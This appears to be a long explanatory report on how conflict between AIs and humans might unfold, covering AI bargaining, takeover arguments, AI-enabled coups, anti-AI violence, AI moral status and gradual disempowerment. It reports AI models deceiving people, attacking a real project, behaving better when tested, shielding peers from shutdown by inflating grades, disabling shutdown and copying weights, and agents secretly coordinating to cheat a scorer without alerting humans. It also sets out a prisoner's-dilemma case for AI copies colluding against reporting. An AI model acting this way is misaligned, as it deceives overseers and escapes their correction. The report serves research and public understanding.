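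AIs can also bargain well. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero scored in the top 10% of human players who played more than one game in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War. It won partly by cooperating, but it also broke promises. In one game it told England that it would help defend the North Sea after agreeing with Germany to attack there. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100,000 negotiations between AI agents that people had instructed. Warm agents got better results overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. So AIs can find deals that benefit both sides, as Barnett expects, but their instructions strongly affected how they bargained.

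In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described a case outside a game. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

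The incident shows that a model can recognise that an action is harmful and still take it to complete a task. It doesn't show that the model wanted power or saw humans as enemies. Legal rights like those Barnett proposes would probably not have helped, because the model was working on a task that humans had given it. The testers had turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards and given it internet access.

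Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when a scenario looks like a test. The same doubt would apply to any test of whether a future AI would keep a bargain. Current models still depend on humans for chips, electricity and maintenance. An AI that didn't depend on humans for these would face different incentives, even if it had behaved perfectly in every earlier test.

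## Would AIs act as one side against humans?

Mohseni's and Saklakov's models each have two players, humans and an AI. In reality there will be millions of AIs, built by different companies and working for different people. If they don't join forces, any AI that attacks humans will also have to fight the AIs that still work for people.

### Hanson on "othering"

Hanson thinks people treat AIs as a single hostile group mainly out of prejudice and fear of change. In Quillette, he calls this "othering", singling out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. People do it when they expect a conflict and think they will do better by refusing to trade or negotiate with outsiders. He thinks this is usually a mistake, because over the last few centuries people have generally gained more by trading with their enemies than by isolating or destroying them.

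He also doubts that the main divide will be between AIs and humans. He sorts the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else. As AIs become more valuable, he expects the first two groups to grow richer compared with the third. In a dispute over taxes on computing, for example, someone who owns shares in a chip maker might side with the AIs that run on its chips against a neighbour who owns no shares.

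Hanson accepts that any coalition that briefly has the most force could kill or rob everyone else. For example, working adults could kill all the retirees today and take their savings. He thinks they don't mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because one such revolution would make the next one easier. An AI that helped rob humans would likewise have to worry that newer AIs would later rob it.

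A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared AIs to clever people. All the clever people in the world could perhaps defeat everyone else if they worked together, but they don't see themselves as a group and have little to gain from forming one. The commenter expected AIs to be similarly divided, and thought that many stories of AI takeover assume they would act together.

History supports comparing conflicts over advanced AI to past human conflicts. Wars have divided people by country, religion, class and language, but hardly ever by intelligence. During the Second World War, Werner Heisenberg did nuclear research for Germany while some of his former colleagues worked on the American atomic bomb.

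However, people who have little else in common sometimes unite because others treat them alike. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that ended slavery there. Most had been born in Africa, and they came from many peoples. But their alliances with European powers depended on what each power offered. Toussaint Louverture, their most famous general, fought for Spain against France until 1794, then changed sides after France abolished slavery. If AIs came to resent being owned or switched off, they might have a similar reason to unite, and humans could weaken that reason by changing how they treat AIs.

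### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agrees that people should be wary of othering, but argues that some differences are good reasons for fear. If someone likes to murder people and is about to gain a lot of power, wanting to stop them isn't prejudice. Carlsmith adds that people like Yudkowsky don't mind that AIs are made of silicon, and are generally happy to care about the welfare of any AI that can feel.

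Hanson expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans because companies will design them for jobs that humans do now. Carlsmith thinks this infers too much about AIs' values from their behaviour. An AI can learn to do an accountant's work without sharing any of an accountant's values.

He also thinks Hanson assumes that laws will keep protecting humans once AIs have most of the hard power, such as control of weapons. Mohseni raised the same problem. Hanson's warning about later revolutions gives AIs some reason to respect property, but they could protect one another's property and still take ours.

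Hanson also argues that our descendants will have very different values from ours even without AI, so it is arbitrary to fear only AIs. Carlsmith answers that if this is true, it's a reason to worry about future humans as well. He admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with people today controlling what later generations value.

Carlsmith's points show that AIs could be dangerous, but not that they would be on the same side, because AIs that don't care about humans might not care about each other either.

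### What could unite AIs

AIs differ from clever people in several ways that could make it easier for them to unite.

A company can run millions of copies of one AI model. Whether the copies have the same interests depends on the model's goal. If the goal is more paperclips in the world, all the copies share the same interest, but if each copy's goal is to keep its own server running, they are rivals for servers.

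Copies may also be able to predict one another. Suppose two AIs could each report a plot to humans or keep quiet. If both keep quiet, they escape and get 3 each. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both report, they get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which reporting is better whatever the other does. But if an AI thinks there is a probability *r* that the other will make the same choice as it does, it can expect 3*r* from keeping quiet and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) from reporting. Keeping quiet is better if *r* is above about 71%. Two humans can rarely be that sure of each other, but two copies with the same information might be. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, since neither AI's choice causes the other's.

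Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and in similar ways, so they might end up with similar goals. But training also teaches them to follow instructions, and different users give them opposing ones. For example, one copy of a model can negotiate for the buyer of a house while another copy negotiates for the seller.

AIs can send each other long documents in seconds, whereas human rebels often have to meet in secret. But the AIs' messages usually pass through computers that humans own and can search.

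**A common interest.** Nearly any AI with lasting goals would have a reason to avoid being shut down or retrained. But one AI's shutdown can benefit another, which might take over its customers. Humans could also reward AIs that report plots, as in the example above.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them were smarter than a human expert. In his example, it takes 10^30 computing operations to train the first AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, and 10^14 operations per second to run it. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

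Karnofsky starts by assuming that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would for later. He says little about how they would coordinate, except for a footnote suggesting they could open email accounts and write to each other.

He needs the premise most when he answers the objection that AIs held by many companies and governments would balance one another. He replies that only the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans matter. This is true if all the AIs are on one side. But if only 10% of the 300 million rebelled, 30 million rebels would face 270 million AIs of similar ability that still worked for humans. The rebels might still win by surprise, but they would be outnumbered nine to one.

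Karnofsky could reply that humans might not know which AIs were loyal. He expects misaligned AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of success, much as would-be revolutionaries avoid hopeless attacks on the government. If humans then had to shut down every AI they suspected, they would lose much of the help they were counting on.

Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily be safer. A single AI that escaped could rent or hack into unused computers and run many copies of itself on them. It would have few other AIs to compete with, and its only allies would be those copies.

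### Do current models protect one another?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether AI models would protect other AIs from being shut down. In some scenarios, a model had to grade another AI's work, knowing that a failing grade would lead to that AI's shutdown. In others, it managed files on a server that held the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and was about to be shut down. The researchers told the model how well it had worked with the other AI, but never asked the model to protect it.

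All eight models sometimes protected other AIs anyway, by raising their grades, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying their weights to another server. They did this more often for AIs that had cooperated with them, in up to 99% of cases, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an attempt to repeat the study with five of the models, found the same pattern in most scenarios, though the rates sometimes differed. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

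The replication then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested this way showed no significant difference in how much they protected humans and AIs. They seem to be lenient towards colleagues of either kind rather than loyal to AIs as a group, since group loyalty should have made them protect the AI more. This is less alarming than an alliance of AIs, but it would still be a problem for a company that used one AI to check another's work.

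The replication also tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of Chinese models. Larger models generally protected other AIs less, though the trend was uneven. These results give no clear sign that this behaviour grows with ability.

Models can also fight each other when people put them on opposite sides, as they did in Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

AIs might also cooperate with their successors. For example, a model that knew it was in training could choose its answers so that later versions kept its goals. If its developers wanted it to have those goals, it would not be siding with AIs against people. But a model with bad goals could preserve them in the same way.

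### The agents that found each other

The best evidence about how AIs cooperate outside a designed experiment comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, so agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents joined the attack.

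*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. One agent that was running out of computing budget handed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Agents also asked other agents to volunteer for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of passing the test. One that still had a large budget hesitated, but agreed after concluding that its own prospects were poor.

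Most of the agents had a selfish, or at least task-related, reason to take part. The researchers used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. It labeled 97 as seeking information about how the test was scored, and only 21 as mentioning helping other agents or the group. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

None of the agents alerted a human, and only three to six appear to have considered it. A human conspiracy of this size would almost certainly have leaked. If each of 1,200 people had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would is about one in 170,000. But some agents thought reporting wasn't their job and others saw no easy way to do it, so their silence is not good evidence of loyalty to one another.

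The agents didn't see themselves as fighting humanity either. They aimed to fool an automated scorer, and the investigation found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. They also got in each other's way. Some ignored requests to wait, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, the agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys.

About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, which fits the idea that copies cooperate easily. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI says it lets agents delegate work and talk to each other in a fraction of its training and testing runs, so they may have learned to cooperate there. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this possibility.

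The incident fills a gap in Karnofsky's argument, because it shows that AIs can find a communication channel and organise themselves within hours. It doesn't support his premise that they would want to overthrow humanity. The test gave them a common interest, which might have disappeared if they had been competing for a single prize.

It also shows why humans can't simply rely on some AIs to watch others. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

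### When people use AIs against other people

AIs might also do exactly what their owners want and still take part in a violent seizure of power. The two sides would then be groups of people, each with AIs.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Forethought, which published the report, thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects.

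At present, a coup needs many willing people, because even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag members out, and the Assembly voted against martial law within about three hours.

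Everyone who has to know about a plot can reveal it. The table shows the chance that a plot stays secret if each member independently has a small chance of reporting it.

| People who must know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting it | Each has a 5% chance of reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove these obstacles. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that are openly loyal to that leader alone. The head of an AI project could secretly build such loyalty into AIs that other people use, such as military robots that pass every security test. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons and hack into the government's systems.

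An army of AI copies would behave more uniformly than a human army. If each of 100 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, at least one will almost certainly refuse, and others may follow. If 100 robots run the same model and receive the same order, they will probably all fire or all refuse. So a model that reliably refused illegal orders could stop a coup more completely than human soldiers could, but a model secretly loyal to the coup's leaders could leave nobody to resist the coup.

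Coups have features of both familiar human conflicts and sudden takeovers. The plotters usually already hold office or command troops, and they want control of an existing state. But a coup can be over before a court or legislature has time to meet. A coup using AIs could succeed without a fast takeoff if a few people gained control of enough AIs before others noticed.

Coup attempts have also succeeded about half the time. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Only 2.6% of the attempts were in Europe, so this is weak evidence about rich democracies. The count also leaves out plots abandoned for lack of supporters. If AI removed the need for supporters, there could be many more attempts, even if half still failed.

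Coups could succeed more often too. Another political scientist, Naunihal Singh, argues that the outcome of a coup depends largely on what officers expect one another to do, because most want to end up on the winning side. A rumour that the plotters are losing can therefore defeat them. AIs with a fixed loyalty would not change sides because of a rumour.

A coup by humans could also turn into a takeover by AIs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a leader who used AIs to seize power would have to trust them, and could not easily use humans to keep them under control. If the AIs turned out to be misaligned, they would already control the army and the government, and the people most likely to resist them would have lost their jobs.

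## Will disputes among people over AI stay within courts and politics?

People might go to war with one another over whether to build advanced AI, before any AI is capable of fighting them. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis made the best-known forecast of such a war at about the time of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. In *The Artilect War*, he expected it to come late in this century and kill billions of people. De Garis himself ran a laboratory at Xiamen University in China that was trying to build an artificial brain, according to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012).

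### De Garis's artilect war

An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is a machine far more intelligent than any human. De Garis estimated that the human brain processes about 10^16 bits per second and that an artilect the size of an asteroid could process 10^52. He expected people to form three groups. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, partly out of something like religious feeling. "Terrans" want to stop them, because artilects might come to see humans as pests. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains, and Terrans would see them as enemies too.

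He expected the conflict to develop in five steps:

1. Household robots get smarter every year, and the industry that makes them becomes the largest in the world.
2. As robots approach human intelligence, the public becomes alarmed and political parties form around the three positions.
3. People begin to assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories.
4. Terrans seize control of a world government and try to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs while they still can.
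5. The Cosmists, who have seen this coming and armed themselves, fight back.

De Garis got his death toll by extending a graph of past wars. He put deaths at 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. If deaths kept growing at their average rate from 1815 to 1945, a major war in 2080 would kill 3 to 12 billion people, though the upper figure is more than the number likely to be alive then.

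The result depends heavily on the first point. Historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people. Starting from 5 million deaths gives a range of about 0.5 to 2 billion. The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people half a century before the First World War. But the main problem is that the graph can only suggest how many people a major war might kill, and gives no reason to think people would start one over AI.

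De Garis's figure also makes the Terrans' decision harder to understand. He thought they would accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people, but by his own forecast the war would kill billions. Suppose there are 10 billion people, and a war would kill 3 billion but certainly stop the artilects. Counting only people already alive, the war saves lives only if artilects have more than a 30% chance of killing everyone. If the war has just an even chance of stopping them, that threshold rises to about 46%. Terrans might fight even if the risk were lower, either because they cared about future generations or because they expected an easy victory, which is what de Garis has them plan for.

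### Would people divide into two camps?

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. The votes usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60, and he thought an even split would make the conflict more bitter. But he also noticed that most people, including himself, had mixed feelings. Undecided people can split as evenly as two groups who hate each other, but only groups who hate each other are likely to form armies.

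Opponents of AI in 2026 have different causes. McCabe (2026) examined this opposition in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. According to a summary in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), some people object to military AI, while others object to surveillance cameras, the resources data centres use, or job losses. Others fear human extinction. Someone who wants a data centre's owner to pay for its electricity has little reason to join a war against everyone who builds AI.

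De Garis also left little room for compromise, because he asked only whether to build artilects. Governments have many options in between, such as limiting what AIs can do, requiring approval for each new model, or delaying development until tests improve. People who think any superhuman AI would kill everyone can't accept even a slightly superhuman one, but they can still gain from a delay or from a limit that keeps AI below the superhuman level.

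### Would there be time to organise a war?

The war de Garis describes requires a slow takeoff, because his Terrans spend years watching robots improve and use that time to form parties, recruit supporters and gather weapons.

Past movements needed that long even when much of the organisation already existed. Opponents of the spread of slavery founded the US Republican Party in 1854, and the Civil War began seven years later, even though the Southern states already had governments, taxes and militias. South Africa's African National Congress was almost 50 years old when it formed an armed wing in 1961, though this was only a year after police shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation.

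If takeoff lasted three months, the Terrans would have to be ready before it began, when the machines still seemed manageable and few people would risk their lives to stop them. De Garis said that Terrans who waited until artilects existed would easily lose. A fast takeoff therefore makes a mass war among humans less likely, but only because someone else would win before most people chose a side.

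A slow takeoff would give the Cosmists more time too. De Garis expected AI to become so important to the economy and the military that nobody could easily stop it. By the time the public was frightened enough to support a war, the Terrans might depend on AI for their food, wages and weapons.

Individuals could still turn to violence during a fast takeoff, because one person can attack a laboratory without a political party or an army. Someone who expects a takeoff next year may feel more pressure to act now.

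### Which past disputes turned violent?

People have fought over new technologies and moral questions before. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the Luddites, skilled English textile workers, first asked for negotiations and regulation. Some turned to other methods only after these had repeatedly failed. From 1811 they smashed machines that let employers make cheaper cloth with less skilled labour, and in 1812 they murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The movement had ended by about 1817.

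Slavery led to a civil war in the United States but not in Britain. In 1833, after a large slave revolt in Jamaica, Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing. In the United States, owners counted enslaved people as property, and by that count they made up nearly a fifth of the country's wealth, almost all of it in the South. When the owners thought they would lose control of the national government, they could use their state governments to leave the Union and raise armies. About 700,000 people died in the war.

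Protests against nuclear power were mostly peaceful, with one bad exception in the Basque Country. The armed separatist group ETA took up the campaign against the Lemóniz nuclear plant, which never opened. Between 1978 and 1982, the group killed five people who worked on the plant, including two senior engineers.

The dispute over abortion in the United States is about moral status, that is, whose interests count. The National Abortion Federation, which represents clinics, recorded 11 murders, 42 bombings and 200 arsons between 1977 and 2022. Both sides have millions of committed supporters, but nearly all of them work through elections, courts and protests.

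| Dispute | Was valuable property at stake? | Was it about moral status? | Did it divide regions? | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Yes | No | Partly | Sabotage, a few killings, executions |
| Slavery in the United States | Yes, close to a fifth of national wealth | Yes | Yes | Civil war |
| Slavery in British colonies | Yes, but Parliament paid the owners | Yes | Colonies against Britain | Revolts, but no civil war |
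| Nuclear power | Yes | No | Mostly no | Rare killings |
| Abortion in the United States | Very little | Yes | Partly | Murders and arson by individuals and small groups |

Five cases can't prove much, but a moral disagreement or a threat to property doesn't seem to be enough to cause a war. In the American case, each side also had territory and a government that could raise an army.

AI involves valuable property. Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But opposition to AI doesn't follow regional lines. Gizmodo's *75 data center projects were disrupted in the first quarter of 2026* reports that 49 American states have groups opposed to data centres. Countries have territory and armies, but a war between them over AI would more likely be about power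 than about whether to build artilects.

### Courts, bills and town councils

One of the largest conflicts over AI in 2026 doesn't fit de Garis's division, because a company that builds AI wanted more limits on its use and a government wanted fewer. In February, Anthropic refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to remove its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which could stop military contractors from using its products.

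Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a court in California ruled that one of the designations was invalid and unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges were worried about Anthropic's control over its model. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivering it, but the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

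Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic and the company responded with legal action, whereas Shulman predicted in 2008 that a government would nationalise a company with such important technology.

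People who want to halt AI have also gone to court. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) that the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five companies in San Francisco to block work on the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A judge may well decide that these laws were never meant for such a case, but the plaintiffs are using the courts to pursue the same goal as de Garis's Terrans.

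In Congress, the disagreement is mostly about how strict to be. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and another would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic circulated a weaker draft that would make the government show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model. None of these is law, and legislators can easily find positions between them, for example by changing how much evidence the regulator needs.

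Data centres have brought far more people into the dispute. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. The *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) from ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence and protest, counted close to 75 demonstrations against data centres by early May. More than 40% of these took place in April, when they made up about 4% of all American demonstrations. In Festus, Missouri, after the council approved a data centre, voters removed all four council members who were up for re-election.

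These opponents often win, and people who can stop a data centre by voting have less reason to turn to violence. New York has introduced the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres. By August 2026, there were more than 500 local restrictions across the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. Data Center Watch, which monitors the opposition, found that 75 projects had been disrupted in the first three months of the year.

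### Attacks on AI companies and data centres

A few people have used violence anyway. Nobody has a complete count because existing databases often classify attacks on technology under other headings (Lubrano, 2026, *War Against Technology*). The table combines Lubrano's list with two later incidents.

| Date | Attack | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France | Surveillance and the war in Gaza |
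| January 2026 | An anarchist group cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin | Fossil fuels and data centres' use of energy |
| 6 April 2026 | Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor, Ron Gibson | A note read "No Data Centers" |
| 7 April 2026 | Anarchists placed incendiary devices at a university technology centre being built in Pisa, Italy | Links between research and war |
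| 7 April 2026 | Anarchists placed incendiary devices at electrical sites near Bourges, France | Power supply to arms factories |
| 10 April 2026 | A man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Fear of human extinction |
| 12 April 2026 | Two people fired shots outside Altman's home | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Activists threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands | Electricity use and the power of the very rich |

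CSIS counts only the Indianapolis shooting and the firebombing as terrorism. Neither attack killed anyone, and CSIS found no link between the attackers. By comparison, Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in his campaign against technology between 1978 and 1996. Vandalism is more common. By early September, people had destroyed more than 240 Flock Safety cameras, which use AI to read number plates. Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) mentions that others had set fire to driverless taxis.

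These events look like de Garis's third step, but only one attacker in the table resembles his Terrans. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, after he allegedly attacked Altman's home and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes an essay in which he argued that advanced civilisations usually conquer less advanced ones, so humans should expect the same from AI. Months before the attack, he wrote online, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

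He posted that on a server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development by peaceful means. A moderator warned him that calling for violence would get him banned. PauseAI condemned the attack and argued that when people have no peaceful way to act on their fears, more of them may act alone.

Threats are much more common than attacks. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found hundreds of threatening posts about data centres between July 2025 and July 2026. Most direct threats of violence were against buildings and equipment, and many posts about burning or killing named no particular target. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis et al., 2026) describes a man who got into Anthropic's lobby in April and told a guard that someone was going to kill one of its executives. Anthropic has spent $2.7 million on personal security for its staff,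 according to World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*. Some threats are not serious. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a man frustrated with Claude's answers told it, apparently as a joke, that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters.

Researchers disagree about whether attacks over AI will escalate. Lubrano expects continued sabotage and some escalation, because attacks on well-known people encourage imitators. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study in which Americans who feared technology more were also more likely to support political violence, though expressing support in a survey is very different from carrying out an attack. CSIS found no campaign and no sign that attackers were copying one another. Its study, published six months after the April attacks,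 listed no later terrorist attack on the AI industry in the United States, which is mild evidence against rapid escalation.

CSIS would worry more if opponents of AI came to believe, as the ANC's leaders did, that peaceful politics could not succeed. Opponents of data centres have little reason to think so, but threats can damage the institutions through which they win. In August, ten days after the council in Marshall, Michigan, voted for a moratorium, police told its members about a death threat. In Emporia, Kansas, officials who received threats moved their meetings online and stopped taking public comments. People who fear extinction have more reason to despair, because they have not yet obtained a federal law or a court order against the most advanced models.

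Established extremist groups could also take up the cause, as ETA did at Lemóniz. According to CSIS, white supremacists in Michigan and Texas already combine opposition to data centres with antisemitic slogans. In June, American authorities stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House. The Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* reports that the accused plotters listed data centres among several grievances.

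### What people think AIs are owed

De Garis also wanted philosophers to consider what rights artilects should have. People now argue about this for existing models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. The rule covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

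Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and can't suffer. In December, TechSpot reported that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", on the grounds that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This objection would matter even if AIs were conscious. But people could protect AIs without teaching them to demand protection, and some writers think AIs with legal rights would have less reason to fight humans.

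Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, and Utah followed in 2024. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or owning property.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, warned in the Guardian in November 2024 that disagreement about AI consciousness could cause "social ruptures". He expected groups to form that saw each other as making terrible mistakes. People who believed AI was conscious would think the others were being cruel to it, while the others would think the believers had fallen for an illusion.

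Surveys show the disagreement he described. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey of American adults, one in five believed that some AI was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of subjective experience, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. If using AI leads people to this belief, the belief will probably spread, but people who already think chatbots are conscious may just use them more.

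The surveys give less support to Birch's prediction of a rupture. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, so some people must have favoured both the ban and legal rights for any sentient AI that exists. That overlap doesn't fit a division into two opposed camps. In a separate survey that Noemi Dreksler and colleagues published in 2025, the typical American put the chance of AI having experiences by 2034 at 30%, and the typical AI researcher at 25%. People this unsure can change their minds without having to abandon a side. But all these surveys predate the leading models of 2026, and none measured what people would give up for their beliefs.

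So far, believers in AI moral status have had to give up very little. Anthropic can ban extreme cruelty to its AIs at almost no cost to its business. Freeing AIs, or paying them, could cost their owners trillions of dollars, and the dispute would then involve both moral status and valuable property, as slavery did. The dispute could also divide regions. Before the Civil War, Northerners and Southerners fought bitterly over whether free states had to return people who had escaped from slavery. If one country treated AIs as persons and another as property, an AI could copy itself across the border in minutes, and the first country would have to decide whether to delete the copy.

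## Could humans lose power with neither a war nor a sudden takeover?

Voters can remove a town council, workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. People have this power largely because institutions need their cooperation. If AIs took over the work that institutions need people to do, people might slowly lose control of firms and governments without anyone attacking them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of that name.

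Humans could lose power without a war, without any group gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and without any AI planning to take over. This could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

### How institutions could drift

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they could not run without people. A firm needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and it has trouble ruling people who don't consent. A culture's beliefs need living people to pass them on, so a belief that killed everyone who held it would die out.

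AI would remove these needs one decision at a time, even if nobody wants people to lose influence. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI that makes fewer mistakes and costs a tenth as much. A rival that keeps its human staff has to charge more and loses customers until it copies the first bank or closes. Governments face similar pressure if countries with automated ministries and armies can act faster than others.

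| Institution | Why it needs people now | What AI could change | Which check this weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Work and spending | AIs do the work, and firms sell mostly to other firms | Strikes, and donations from wages to parties and campaigns |
| States | Taxes, administration, defence and consent | AI companies pay most taxes, and AIs run offices and police | Protests, tax revolts and officials' refusal to obey |
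| Culture | People create it and pass it on | AIs produce most news, entertainment and conversation | Public demand for change |

People usually correct one institution by using another, for example by electing a government that will regulate a company. That becomes harder if companies, government and the media all drift from human control together. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies has reason to favor them over unemployed voters. If AIs also write most of what those voters read, fewer of them may notice anything wrong. The state could tax AI and pay everybody an income, but people who lived on that income would have little work or tax to withhold in protest if the state cut it.

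David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that humans could lose power this way even if AIs faithfully followed their operators' goals. He put the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%. That estimate is a personal judgement, and nobody has a model that could calculate this probability.

### A slow loss of control that ends suddenly

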